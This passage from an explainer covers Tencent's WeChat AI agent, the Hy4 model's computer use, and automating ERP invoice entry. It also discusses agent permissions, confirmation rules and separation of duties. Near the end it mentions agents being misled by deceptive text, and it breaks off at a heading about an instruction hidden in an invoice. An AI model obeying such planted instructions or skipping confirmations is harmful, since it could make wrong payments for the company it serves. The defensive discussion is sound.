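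An agent with both a skill and access to the screen can use the skill for the parts of the order that the code handles and the screen for the rest. It could call `add_to_cart` with the drink and the size, find and close an advertisement on the screen, and then open the cart to check the quantity. 虎嗅网 assumes a combination like this. The design is sensible, but Tencent has not confirmed it.

### Development mode

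In development mode, the developer decides and describes what WeChat AI can do. The fullest account is 钛媒体's article of 28 October, which is labelled as AI-generated, so its finer details need some caution.

The developer splits the mini-program into small functions, which WeChat calls atomic interfaces, and small pieces of screen, called atomic components. For the coffee shop, the functions might be:

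```
find_store(location)                       -> store_id
find_drink(store_id, name)                 -> drink_id, sizes, price
create_order(store_id, drink_id, size, n)  -> order_id
```

The developer also writes a manual, called the skill, that sets out the sequence of steps and where each value comes from. To place an order, the agent has to get a `store_id` from the first function and a `drink_id` from the second. It can't pass the customer's own words for the drink to `create_order`.

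WeChat also requires a function's reply to state what happened before it gives the next step. For example, the reply could state that the function has found the order data, then that the agent should show a confirmation card and wait for the user to tap it. If the reply contains only the instruction to show a card, the model may skip the confirmation. The model gives more weight to these replies than to parameter descriptions, and the least weight to the manual, so developers should put important rules in the reply.

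Much of the work is writing down rules that nobody had to explain before. A customer who sees an empty list of shops knows to try another address, but an agent needs an instruction for that case.

A finished skill must pass an evaluation, scoring at least 80 points each for service delivery, interaction and performance, and at least 60 for how many situations it covers. WeChat has published these minimum scores, but not how WeChat AI chooses between two coffee shops whose skills both pass.

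By late October, ordinary developers still couldn't submit anything in development mode, so a small shop could only use auto mode. WeChat told developers in its documentation to keep the new code out of their released versions, and the evaluation tool was unavailable while WeChat upgraded it. Large companies had started much earlier. Trip.com told the magazine *Caijing* that it had connected through development mode in mid-April, nearly two months before WeChat published the rules. China Economic Review's *WeChat to integrate AI agent for food delivery, ride hailing apps* (2026) lists Meituan, Tongcheng Travel and Didi alongside Trip.com in the first tests.

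### From a coffee demonstration to 30 million daily users

On 2 June, the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent was building an agent for WeChat. People who had seen an early demonstration said a user swiped right and typed a request, and the agent compared coffee shops by taste and price and ordered a coffee through a mini-program, as 虎嗅网 recounts. Tencent's shares rose by about 10% that day.

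Tencent opened the scheme to developers six days later and, on 21 June, began a limited user test of the assistant, by then named Xiaowei (小微). 财经故事荟's *腾讯不当“AI老登”，微信Agent能否炸场？* (2026) cites a blogger's estimate of about a million testers, most of them mini-program developers. *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Tencent was aiming for a full public launch in the third quarter.

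The first version restricted what the assistant could do. In a hands-on test in June, 财经网 found that it could send messages, start voice calls, set reminders and prepare a gift of money, with the user confirming each message or payment. It could summarise a group chat only if the user called it from within that chat. It wrote several comments for a video on WeChat's video service but said it couldn't post them.

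That last refusal contrasts with 智东西's November test of Hy4, in which the model posted a comment in WeChat's desktop application by clicking. The tests used different versions and parts of WeChat, so they don't show which model is more capable. But posting a comment is easy for an agent that can call a function inside WeChat to do it, so Tencent had most likely chosen not to give its assistant that function.

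The assistant's use of mini-programs was similarly limited. For a food delivery, it found the shop and filled in the order, and the user only had to confirm the payment, according to 虎嗅网. WeChat's documentation describes an assistant that shows a mini-program's components in half the screen and completes the task there. In practice, 虎嗅's *微信6年来最大改版* (2026) found that most tasks still sent the user into the mini-program. It suggested that WeChat was protecting businesses that want customers to see their pages, and pointed out that a taxi service or a phone top-up has little to lose if customers skip them.

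WeChat has since added uses for the assistant and ways to open it. In September it tested a feature in which one user's assistant contacts a friend's assistant to arrange a meal or compare schedules, and the two people step in only to give authorisation and make key decisions, according to TechNode. By late October, WeChat had disclosed 16 places where users could open the assistant, and outside testers had counted 28. According to 钛媒体's summary of tests by several outlets, the assistant did fairly well on short jobs, such as ordering a coffee or looking up an order, and clearly worse on compound requests and tasks of more than three steps.

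Tencent's president, Martin Lau, gave the first usage figure on 18 November, when he said that the assistant had 30 million daily users. That is about 2% of WeChat's 1.449 billion monthly users. Lau also said that Tencent was still adding testers, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯刘炽平：微信“小微”日活达3000万* (2026). Tencent had therefore missed its third-quarter target for a full launch. The 30 million figure includes anyone who interacts with the assistant in any way, and Tencent has not said how many of them use it to operate a mini-program.

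### The model behind WeChat AI

WeChat AI runs mainly on WeLM, a language model that the WeChat team developed and first released in 2022. It passes some questions to a DeepSeek model.

Tencent has not announced a role for Hy4. Its third-quarter results describe Hy4 and the assistant's wider test as separate achievements and list Hy and Xiaowei as separate products. Hiring also suggests that WeChat intends to keep making its own models. 时代财经's *腾讯“赛马”走到大模型十字路口* (2026) reported in August that the WeChat team was recruiting for every stage of model development, from data preparation and initial training to reinforcement learning and evaluation.

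Cost is an obvious reason for the separation. According to 钛媒体, Lau explained that many agents serve a small number of paying customers, but Tencent wants this one to reach everyone on WeChat, so it uses a small model. On the assumptions used earlier, a 50-step task on the screen costs about 1.8 yuan at Hy4's list prices. If each of the 30 million daily users ran one such task a day, the bill would be 54 million yuan a day, or about 5 billion yuan a quarter. For comparison, all of Tencent's new AI products reduced its operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter. If all of WeChat's monthly users ran one such task a day, the bill would be nearly 50 times larger.

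Tencent's own costs are presumably below its list prices, and an order through a skill takes far fewer than 50 steps. Hy4 flash also costs about 95% less than Hy4. Tencent could therefore afford to use a Hy model for some requests, and might do so without saying much about it, but there is currently no evidence that it does.

The small model also limits the assistant. When an analyst on the results call compared the assistant with Muse, Meta's personal agent, Lau agreed that it was less powerful and said this was deliberate. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that he expected it to catch up in a year or 18 months.

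### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tried to operate WeChat without joining any scheme. On 1 December 2025 it released a preview of an assistant based on its chatbot Doubao, on a phone made by ZTE. A user could ask the assistant to compare prices or send a message, and it would open the apps, read the screen visually and tap the buttons. To tap, it used `INJECT_EVENTS`, an Android permission that lets system software send taps to other apps. Ordinary apps can't get this permission, so ByteDance needed ZTE's cooperation.

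Within about two days, users of the phone reported that WeChat was logging them out or blocking them from logging in. On 3 December, ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. It said the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation. WeChat said it had taken no special measures and that the phone had probably triggered its existing security controls. Two days later, ByteDance also restricted the assistant in banking and payment apps, in some games, and in tasks that earn users rewards.

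These accounts are compatible. A security system built to catch fraud looks for taps generated by software, and legitimate agents produce the same taps as fraudulent ones. Such a system could have blocked ByteDance's phone without WeChat singling it out, although WeChat could have made an exception and didn't.

The assistant could read the screen and had its user's consent, but it failed in WeChat because the app's owner had not consented.

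Tencent's management holds that operating systems should stay neutral and must not take over an app's functions without permission, 虎嗅 reports. One good reason for this is that an assistant that reads a messaging app's screen also reads messages from people who haven't agreed to it. The principle also suits Tencent commercially, because the assistants built into phones are the main rivals of its own. The security argument alone can't explain why WeChat AI should be the agent that gets access, though Tencent can at least control what its own assistant does with the messages.

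### Commands from phone makers' assistants

Six months after the dispute, WeChat began giving outside assistants limited official access. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) reported on 4 June that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to let their assistants send WeChat messages and start voice and video calls. Honor had already introduced the feature on some phones through its assistant, Yoyo. Apple's Siri could send WeChat messages before this, but Tencent had kept outside assistants from doing much more in the app.

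Chang calls this a major shift for Tencent, and it is one compared with the treatment of the Doubao phone. But the announced feature covers only messages and calls. An Honor owner can ask Yoyo to tell a friend that coffee is on its way, but the feature does not let Yoyo order the coffee from a mini-program. Tencent opened functions that help people use WeChat more, but not those that would let another company's assistant choose where they buy.

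| Agent | Way into WeChat | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat AI | Tencent's own access, plus each developer's permission | Prepare messages and payments, use mini-programs that have joined |
| Phone makers' assistants | Agreement with WeChat | Send messages, start calls |
| Doubao phone assistant | The phone's screen, without WeChat's agreement | Nothing after ByteDance switched the function off in December 2025 |
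| Hy4 in WorkBuddy | The screen of the desktop application | Posted a comment and summarised a group chat in 智东西's test |

Hy4's position is less settled than the table suggests, because anyone can download the weights and run the model in their own harness. It would click as well there as it does in WorkBuddy, but WeChat would treat it like any other outside software that sends taps. WeChat's user agreement forbids using the service through software that Tencent hasn't authorised, so a shop that used Hy4 this way to answer customers on WeChat would risk its account.

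### Is joining voluntary?

Tencent says each developer decides whether to join, and that staying out does not affect a mini-program's existing service. Customers can still search for it, open it and pay in it.

虎嗅网 accepts this but argues that it protects only the customers a business already has. If people get used to ordering coffee with one sentence, WeChat AI will send new customers to shops that have joined, and those customers may never learn that the others exist. The writer recalls that mini-programs were also voluntary when they appeared in 2017 and later became standard for shops. He also notes that Tencent began offering developers free cloud services, 100 million tokens for its Hunyuan models and a recommended place in WeChat in January, then asked for access to their code in June.

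The prediction is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect yet. On a given day, 2% of WeChat's users use the assistant, and an unknown share of those order anything, so a shop that stays out probably loses little today. That could change quickly after a full launch. Tencent has a financial reason to push for this. Lau mentioned a possible fee for matching one agent with another, which 卫夕指北 interprets as a commission on orders that WeChat AI sends to businesses such as Luckin or Meituan.

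虎嗅网's second complaint is about Tencent reading mini-programs' source code. In auto mode, Tencent uses the code to decide for itself what a mini-program can do and how to describe it. Apple also asks developers to adapt their apps for Siri, through a system called App Intents, but the developer declares what the app can do, and Apple doesn't need to read the source code.

Developers already have to upload a mini-program's code to WeChat to publish it, so part of this complaint is weaker than it sounds. They now also grant the right to turn that code into skills. This matters to a business whose way of taking orders is part of its competitive advantage, and the developer can't correct a skill that describes the business badly. Development mode addresses the complaint because it works much like App Intents, but most developers still couldn't use it by late October.

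A skill written for WeChat is also of little use elsewhere. MCP, the standard that links models to tools, lets any model use a tool that supports it. WeChat has built its own version on top of MCP, arguing that mini-programs differ too much from web services for the standard version to suit them. If other platforms do the same, a coffee shop will have to write a separate skill for each assistant it wants to support.

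Joining has drawbacks too. If a customer uses WeChat AI without opening the mini-program, the business can't show them advertisements on its pages. It may also be unable to tell whether an order came from the assistant or from the customer's own search, which makes the assistant's value hard to measure. 钛媒体 found developers asking in WeChat's forum whether their existing tracking and advertising would still work, but found no clear answer.

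Some developers could gain, however. A small shop that few people find by searching might get more orders if WeChat AI picks it for being close and having the right drink. An established brand would lose some of its advantage, since the customer may not notice whose coffee the assistant ordered. This depends on how WeChat AI ranks the candidates, which Tencent hasn't disclosed.

### Building a mini-program is a different matter

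WorkBuddy has been able to create and publish mini-programs since 24 September 2026. The user describes a mini-program, such as a form for reporting repairs, and WorkBuddy writes it, shows a preview and submits it. According to 凤凰网, the user doesn't have to install WeChat's developer tools or upload code by hand. The user can link an existing mini-program account or start with a 14-day trial version. WorkBuddy can also convert a web page into a mini-program.

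This is programming, and it does not require the ability to find a button on someone else's page. It also came out six weeks before the final version of Hy4, so it is not evidence of what Hy4 can do on a screen. Permission is simpler here because the account belongs to the user, but the finished mini-program still has to pass WeChat's ordinary review.

A company may find it easier to build a small mini-program than to get an agent to operate an awkward one. For example, a repair form can collect requests from staff on their phones. A person or an agent then has to enter those requests in the company's own maintenance system, and the company, not WeChat, decides who may operate that system.

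## Approval systems and ERP screens that offer no API

WeChat can block outside agents from mini-programs, but it doesn't control a company's own stock or accounting system. A company that wants an agent to work in that system can give the agent an account. Hy4's ability to click through screens may therefore be more useful in old business software than in WeChat.

### The argument for Hy4

Tencent hasn't announced that Hy4 will operate approval systems or ERP screens. Neither Dotson's launch report nor TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) predicts it. The expectation is an inference from three premises:

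1. Much business software has no API that an agent could use.
2. Hy4 can operate any program that has a screen.
3. Tencent already reaches the people who use this software, through WeChat, WeCom and WorkBuddy.

If all three were true, Tencent could automate a lot of clerical work without waiting for other software companies. Wang Zhiyuan made a similar argument on 虎嗅网 in June, but about WeChat AI, mini-programs and the models from WeChat's own researchers.

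Tencent reaches users through WeChat. ciw.news' *Tencent's AI gamble runs through WeChat* argued in June that Tencent was positioning itself as a connector between services rather than as the maker of the best model. But an employee who has WeChat on their phone can't give Tencent access to their employer's ERP, because the employer's IT department makes that decision.

Testers have watched Hy4 click in WeChat and in a browser, but its two Blender trials relied on scripts, so the claim that it can operate any screen goes too far. WorkBuddy's launch notice for computer use also warns that recognition varies between programs, according to 凤凰网.

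Several Tencent announcements come close to the inference. Tencent Cloud's *Tencent Hunyuan Hy4 Preview on ADP* recommends the preview for "cross-system enterprise workflows", but the preview couldn't process images, so this must mean calling tools. The same page recommends a more economical option for routine workflow automation and ticket handling, which is closer to what a clerk entering invoices does. According to a release carried by the newswire AAP, companies can build agents from version 4.0 of Tencent's agent platform into their existing ERP and customer-management software, which is also integration rather than clicking through screens.

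The WorkBuddy beta of 20 November is the closest match because it operates old programs through the screen. 快科技's *中国使用量最高AI产品！腾讯WorkBuddy上线电脑操控能力* (2026) gives the examples of looking up a student's record and registering equipment that an employee is borrowing. An agent that can find the right employee in a list and complete the equipment form has most of the skills needed for an ERP form. Tencent still hasn't said which model operates the screen.

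### Why business software lacks an API

The simplest reason a system has no API is its age. A stock system from the late 1990s may consist of a Windows program on each clerk's computer and a database on a server. An outside program could write to the database directly, but the rules for checking entries are often in the Windows program. For instance, the database may accept a delivery larger than the order even though the Windows program would reject it. Entering data through the screen can therefore be the safest method, because it is the only one that applies the rules.

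Licence terms are another obstacle, because some vendors charge extra for the API or for every person who benefits from it. In 2017, the English High Court ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP additional licence fees because customers and sales staff had used SAP's system indirectly through software built on Salesforce. SAP had claimed more than £54 million.

Using the screen doesn't necessarily avoid licensing problems. Many licences are priced per user, and a vendor could object to one agent account doing the work of five clerks. A company should check its contract before it gives an agent a login.

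Other systems are custom-built. A contractor wrote the program for one factory, and ten years later nobody has the source code or remembers how it works. Even when an API could be built, it may not be worth the money. Suppose connecting a form would cost 60,000 yuan, and a clerk spends two hours a week on that form. At 40 yuan an hour, the clerk's time costs about 4,000 yuan a year, so the connection would take about 15 years to pay for itself.

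The lack of an API is easy to overstate. Yonyou and Kingdee, two of China's largest ERP vendors, offer APIs for their current cloud products. Many older systems can import a spreadsheet, so an agent could upload 500 invoices in one file instead of filling in the form 500 times. It makes sense to look for an import function before using an agent to fill in forms.

### Clerks, connectors and scripts

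Many companies still have a clerk copy the data. This works with any software, and an experienced clerk notices when a supplier who usually charges 3,000 yuan sends a bill for 30,000. But copying by hand is slow and dull, and people make typing errors.

A connector is better when the software's owner is willing to build one. 中华网 reported that customers of the merchant platform 小鹅通 no longer had to export tables and compare them by hand after it extended its WorkBuddy connector. But 小鹅通 had to do the engineering, which the owner of a discontinued stock system won't do.

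Companies have long used robotic process automation (RPA) for software without a connector. An RPA script repeats fixed clicks and keystrokes in the existing program, so it needs no cooperation from the vendor and enters every invoice the same way.

#### How a script finds a field

An RPA script has to know where to type. In a common format, the instruction for finding the box for an invoice's net amount might look like this:

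```
<wnd app='erp.exe' title='Supplier invoice' />
<ctrl name='Net amount' role='editable text' />
```

The script looks for a window titled "Supplier invoice" in the program `erp.exe`, and then for an editable box named "Net amount". It gets these names from the program's accessibility data, so it can still find the window and the box if someone moves the window or changes its colours.

If the vendor renames the box "Amount excl. tax", the script finds no box named "Net amount" and stops with an error. The invoices remain unprocessed until someone corrects the script, but the accounts are still right.

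Many old programs don't name their boxes at all. The script's developer may then have to identify the box by its position:

```
<ctrl role='editable text' idx='4' />
```

The script identifies the net amount field as the fourth text box in the window. If an update adds a "Discount" box above it, the new box becomes the fourth, and the script types the net amount there. Unless the program rejects a discount of 12,720 yuan, the script continues without an error and repeats the mistake on every invoice until someone notices.

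#### What a model does differently

A model that reads the screen looks for a box whose label fits the purpose. It can recognise that "Amount excl. tax" and "Net amount" mean the same thing, and an extra box higher on the form makes little difference.

*5.4 实战：桌面自动化案例*, a chapter of an online guide to computer use, gives a similar example. An agent has to copy ten customers' names and addresses from a spreadsheet into an old customer-management page. The page has no API and generates a random internal identifier for each input box, so a script can't rely on them. The model instead finds the white box beside the word "Name", types the name, and waits for a success message before moving on to the next customer.

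Traditional automation can sometimes do this job, although the guide presents it as unable to. A script can look for the word "Name" and use the next box. RPA products have offered this kind of search for years, along with tools that match pictures of buttons. The model's advantage is that it can handle changes the developer didn't predict, such as a new label or an unexpected message.

The same flexibility makes the model less predictable. A form may have one box for the invoice date and another for the posting date, and a model might choose correctly 499 times and wrongly once. The model is also slower than a script and uses tokens on every invoice, while a finished script costs almost nothing to run.

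A company can combine the two by using the script for ordinary invoices and calling the model only when the script can't find a box. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a similar arrangement, in which a custom harness mixes visual operation of the interface with control through code. The model could also propose a correction to the script. Once a person approves it, the script could process the next invoice without the model.

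### One supplier invoice

Suppose a company has bought 40 office chairs at 318 yuan each. The net amount is 12,720 yuan, the 13% tax is 1,653.60 yuan, and the total is 14,373.60 yuan. The company uses WeCom for messages and approvals and keeps its accounts in an old ERP program with no API or import function.

The supplier sends the invoice to the company's purchaser in WeCom. A company that wants its own software to collect invoices has to create an application in WeCom's administration pages, choose its name, logo and who can see it, and provide a server address. According to Tencent Cloud's guide, the server has to follow WeCom's instructions exactly when it answers a verification request. The application receives messages that people send to it, so the purchaser would forward the invoice there. With WorkBuddy's link to WeCom, the agent may be able to find the invoice in the purchaser's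 chats instead.

If the invoice is an electronic file, the agent can extract the text with a command, and the digits will be exact. If it is a photograph, the model has to read the digits from the image. Either way, a short script can check that 40 × 318 = 12,720 and that the net amount and the tax add up to the total. If the model misread the total as 14,873.60, the script would find a 500 yuan discrepancy and the agent would read the invoice again.

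WeCom's approvals function has an API that lets a program submit a request and look up the result. The agent fills in the request and attaches the invoice, and the purchaser's manager decides. If a company has its own old approval system with no API, the agent would have to use the screen for this step too.

A Tencent Cloud developer article on besthub.dev says that WeCom offers standard interfaces for connecting a company's existing ERP, but this ERP has no interface to connect to. The agent therefore opens the supplier invoice form on the screen, selects the supplier and types the order number. The ERP fills in the 40 chairs and their price. The agent adds the invoice's number, date, net amount and tax, and saves the entry.

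To check a saved entry, the agent opens it again. In many programs, it can copy the text from each box to the clipboard and have a script compare it with the invoice, character by character. It should not rely on reading the digits from another screenshot, because it could misread them the same way twice.

| Step | How the agent does it | What would catch a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the invoice | Connector | The agent hasn't copied any digits yet |
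| Reading it | Command for a file, vision for a photograph | The arithmetic, for amounts |
| Approval | Connector | The manager, by looking at the attached invoice |
| Entering it in the ERP | Screen | The ERP's comparison with the order |
| Checking the entry | Screen and clipboard | A script's comparison with the invoice |
| Payment | A person in the finance department | The finance department, or later the supplier |

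So the agent needs the screen only for the ERP, where Hy4's ability to click would matter. The rest of the job depends on connectors, reading and a few simple scripts.

#### The digits that nothing checks

The approval doesn't protect the company from typing errors in the ERP, because the manager has already approved the correct amount. If the agent then types 17,220 instead of 12,720, the ERP will probably reject the entry because it is 35% above the order. But companies often allow small differences for delivery charges or rounding, and an ERP that allows 5% would accept 12,270, which is only 3.5% too low, although the clipboard check would catch this error.

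An error in the invoice number is even harder to notice, because the number has no arithmetic relation to anything else on the page. Accounting programs use this number to detect duplicate invoices. If the agent gets one digit wrong and the supplier sends the invoice again a month later, the ERP treats the second copy as new, and the company could pay for the chairs twice. Comparing both entries with the order would prevent this, but some invoices, such as those for electricity or repairs, have no order.

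In China, a company can check an invoice's number, date and amount on the tax authority's verification website. If the agent has misread the number, the website won't find a matching invoice, which makes this a much better check than asking the model to confirm its own reading.

#### Does it save money?

An agent might take about 20 steps to enter one invoice in the ERP. Under the earlier token assumptions, this costs about 0.54 yuan per invoice at Hy4's list prices, or about 270 yuan a month for 500 invoices.

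If a clerk needs four minutes to enter an invoice and one minute to review the agent's entry, the agent saves 25 hours a month, worth 1,000 yuan at 40 yuan an hour. After 270 yuan in costs, the company comes out 730 yuan ahead. If a proper review takes three minutes, the agent saves only about eight hours, worth 333 yuan, and the net gain falls to about 60 yuan.

The savings therefore depend more on how quickly a person can check the work than on the model's price. Automatic checks like the clipboard comparison help because they let the clerk review only the invoices that fail.

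Cheng (2026), in *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers*, reported doubts about whether many automated functions were useful in practice, and asked whether WeChat, mini-program operators or merchants would pay for the tokens. An ordinary company can more easily work out whether automation is worth the money, because it pays for both the agent and the clerk.

### How well agents do on business software

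Tencent has published no results for Hy4 on ERP or approval software. Researchers have tested other models on similar work, though mostly in 2025, when models were much weaker at using computers.

*TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark first released in December 2024 by Xu, Song and colleagues, tests agents in a simulated software company. Agents can use a browser, a command line and the company's chat system, where simulated coworkers answer questions. In a 2025 update, the best agent completed 30% of the 175 tasks. Agents generally did better at programming than at administrative and finance tasks, which many people find easier.

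In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues tested agents on Salesforce, a widely used program for managing customers. The agents queried the data directly instead of using the screen. The leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the request contained everything they needed, but only about 35% when they had to ask for missing information. With an API, an agent doesn't have to find the right button, but it still has to understand the task.

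*SCUBA*, by Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), tested agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce's screens, based on interviews with its users. The best agent completed 39%. Agents built on open models completed less than 5%, although some of these models had done well on OSWorld. Good results on ordinary desktop programs evidently didn't carry over to an unfamiliar business program.

When the researchers gave the agents demonstrations of such tasks, the best success rate rose to 50% and the agents took less time. This is encouraging for a company with an unusual ERP, because a clerk can record the correct procedure once and every later run can use it.

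*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025), from the RPA company UiPath, tested five models separately on simple actions and longer workflows. The models completed 67% to 85% of the simple tasks but only 9% to 19% of the complex ones. People who had never used the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones, so complex work in unfamiliar business software is hard for people too. UiPath sells conventional automation as well as AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models alone are unreliable.

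| Benchmark | How agents worked | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Browser, command line and chat | 175 | 30% |
| CRMArena-Pro | Direct queries | 19 types | about 58%, or 35% with follow-up questions |
| SCUBA | Mostly the screen | 300 | 39%, or 50% with demonstrations |
| UI-CUBE | Screen | 226 | 85% of simple tasks, 19% of complex ones |

The models of late 2026 would almost certainly score higher than these figures. The leading models of August 2026 scored about twice as high on OSWorld as OpenAI's agent did in 2025. A similar improvement on Salesforce would make agents useful for many more tasks.

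The 2026 tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues used other kinds of software. Yuan and colleagues' list of failures in long workflows is probably more relevant to the invoice. An agent that guesses instead of asking, or skips a final check, can enter the wrong amount without misclicking.

Instead of relying on these benchmarks, a company can give the agent last month's invoices and a test copy of the ERP, then compare its entries with the ones the clerks made. If the agent enters 200 invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. At 500 invoices a month, that would be seven or eight mistakes.

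### What Tencent sells to companies

Tencent's business products mostly use connectors, such as WorkBuddy's links to an employee's WeCom chats, email, documents and calendar. Tencent has also promised Hy4-based functions for teams in Projects, a forthcoming WorkBuddy feature. WeCom's own assistant, Dayuan (大圆), also runs Hy4, according to 东方财富网.

These links help with the invoice because they can show the agent who ordered the chairs and whether the supplier promised a discount in a chat, neither of which it could learn from the ERP form alone. But they don't help it save the entry in an ERP that has no API.

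Outside software companies can build connectors, as 小鹅通 did. Tencent opened a developer platform for WorkBuddy at the start of September, followed a day later by an edition for the finance industry, according to headlines on 每经网, a Chinese business news site. As more software companies join, WorkBuddy will need to click through screens less often. The programs still without connectors will tend to be old, custom-built or closed, and those are also the hardest to operate through the screen.

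WorkBuddy's enterprise edition has role-specific agents for departments such as sales and legal. By default, these agents have no access to company systems and work only with what an employee gives them. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a company has to set up access before an agent can enter an invoice in those systems.

The computer-use beta adds access to programs that no connector covers. It can work in the background while the user writes a document or answers messages in another program, and a small window shows its progress. This is an improvement on 智东西's early November test, in which Hy4 took over the mouse. The user still has to avoid clicking in the ERP while the agent is using it, because a click could move the cursor to another box in the middle of an entry.

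*Tencent's AI Agent Surge*, by the business writer Jeffrey Towson, describes two ways to start a WorkBuddy job from WeChat. In cloud mode, the job runs on Tencent's servers and the user's computer can be off. In local mode, a WeChat mini-program acts as a remote control for a computer that must be on and connected. An old ERP program installed on an office computer would need local mode. If local mode works with the new beta, a purchaser could photograph a paper invoice in the warehouse, send it from a phone and have the agent enter it into the ERP program on the office computer.

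Tencent has plenty of customers who could try this. 快科技 reports that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users by early November and processed more than 100 trillion tokens a day. That averages about 10 million tokens per user, roughly what three 50-step screen tasks would use under the earlier assumptions. Computer use wasn't available yet, so all of this usage came from other work. The figures show that companies and individuals already give WorkBuddy long jobs, but they don't show whether those users trust it with their accounts.

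### Two rivals

Microsoft offered this before Hy4 and WorkBuddy did. In April 2025, 19 months before Hy4 came out, it announced computer use for Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents. In *Announcing computer use in Microsoft Copilot Studio for UI automation*, Charles Lamanna wrote that agents could operate websites and desktop programs without an API, and gave entering invoice data in an accounting system as an example. The central claim made for Hy4 is the same, and it concerns almost the same task.

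The two products suit different companies. At its launch, Microsoft's feature ran on computers that Microsoft hosted, so a company could automate a process without tying up an employee's computer. WorkBuddy's beta operates the programs on the user's own computer, which makes it easier to reach an old ERP that runs only on the office network and lets an employee start without an IT project. But the automation stops when the user turns the computer off.

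Alibaba's Qoder is a closer rival. Its desktop agent, QoderWork, also clicks buttons, fills in forms and switches between programs on the user's computer. Once the user has turned on "Computer Control", granted two system permissions and described the task, QoderWork decides when to use the screen.

Tencent's advantage over QoderWork therefore comes from the material in WeCom rather than the ability to click. A company that receives and approves its invoices in WeCom has a good reason to try WorkBuddy first. For a company that uses another messaging service, the agent's accuracy on its ERP matters more, and the company can compare several agents on the same 200 invoices.

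## Permissions, mistakes and hostile text on the screen

When a clerk logs in to an ERP, the program checks the password once and then treats every click in that window as the clerk's. If an agent takes over the mouse, the ERP can't distinguish its clicks from the clerk's, so the agent can do everything the clerk can, whether or not its task requires it.

### What the agent inherits

An agent that works through a clerk's account gets all of the account's permissions, even if it only has to enter one invoice. If the account can also change suppliers' bank details and export the customer list, so can the agent. If the clerk is logged in to email and the company's bank, the agent may be able to reach those too. The ERP's log records everything under the clerk's name, so it won't show whether the clerk or the agent typed a wrong amount.

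An API key can be much narrower. For a modern accounting program, a company might give the agent a key with these limits:

```
read:     suppliers, orders
create:   draft invoices, up to 200 a day
expires:  31 December 2026
```

If the agent tries to change a bank account with this key, the server rejects the request. The clerk could instead tell the agent not to touch bank details, but that only works if the model follows the instruction. But some programs offer a single key with access to everything, which is no safer than the clerk's password.

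A company can get similar protection on the screen by giving the agent its own ERP account, with a role that can only enter invoices. The ERP then enforces the limit, and its log records which entries the agent made. This doesn't always work, because some old programs have only two roles, user and administrator. Running the agent on a separate virtual machine with no email or banking also helps. WorkBuddy's beta runs on the employee's own computer, so the agent can reach the employee's other programs.

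### When to ask for confirmation

In June, 虎嗅网 asked which actions WeChat's agent should be able to take alone, such as paying, posting a confirmation in a group or cancelling an order. The writer thought that drawing this line might be the hardest part of the whole project. A good starting point is whether the user can undo the action:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
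| Reading | Nothing has changed, but nobody can recall data that has left the company | Limit which programs and files the agent can see |
| Drafting | Yes, by deleting the draft | No confirmation |
| Sending | Rarely, once the recipient has read it | Confirm the recipient and the text |
| Paying | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Confirm the amount and the account every time |
| Approving | Until someone acts on the approval | Leave it to the approver |

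Having the agent ask permission before every step doesn't work, because the clerk will soon click "yes" without reading. If an invoice takes 20 steps, 500 invoices a month produce 10,000 questions, or nearly 500 per working day. Asking once before each entry is saved would reduce this to about 24 a day, and a single list of the day's payments would be even easier to read properly.

Browser warnings show how this happens. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million of them. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, which were often false alarms, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. So people respond to warnings, especially if most of them are about real threats.

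The question should also give the clerk details to check, as in "Pay 14,373.60 yuan to an account that changed yesterday?" rather than just "Continue with payment?" The harness should take these details from the payment form and the supplier's record, because a model that has misunderstood the task will also describe the payment wrongly. Each confirmation should cover only one payment, so that an agent that doesn't notice a payment went through has to ask again before it retries.

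OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes three layers of protection for Operator, the computer-using agent it released in January 2025. The agent refuses some high-risk tasks and asks for confirmation before critical actions, while separate systems monitor it for threats. OpenAI (2025) kept these layers when it replaced the underlying model in May of that year. In the original tests, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases in which it should have. That is a good rate for a model's own judgement, but it would mean that 8 in 100 payments went through without confirmation. A fixed rule in the harness or at the bank is safer, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a payment.

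### Why one agent shouldn't request and approve

In an approval system, the purchaser asks for money and the manager decides whether the company should spend it. The manager can catch the purchaser's mistakes, and a dishonest purchaser needs an accomplice to pay an invented supplier. China's finance ministry and four other state bodies included this separation of duties in their 2008 basic standard for companies' internal controls.

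An agent that works in both the purchaser's and the manager's sessions removes the protection of having a second person approve a purchase. The log doesn't reveal this, because it still shows a request from the purchaser and an approval from the manager, at different times and from different accounts.

Suppose the purchaser's agent misreads 20 of 1,000 invoices. A manager who compares each request with the attached invoice might catch 16 errors, leaving 4. If the same agent also approves the requests, relying on its first reading, all 20 could get through.

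Having a second agent approve the first one's actions helps less than it seems to. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that many of a company's agents may share one underlying model, which can create weaknesses across all of them. Two agents that both run on Hy4 may misread the same smudged digit or be misled by the same deceptive text.

An agent can still do a lot of the approver's work, such as fetching the order, comparing prices and pointing out that the supplier has already sent an invoice for the same amount. The manager then approves from an account the agent can't use. A company may decide that nobody needs to check each small routine claim, such as a taxi fare under 50 yuan. It can set this as a fixed rule in the approval system, with a monthly limit, which is more predictable than letting a model decide.

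### An instruction hidden in an invoice

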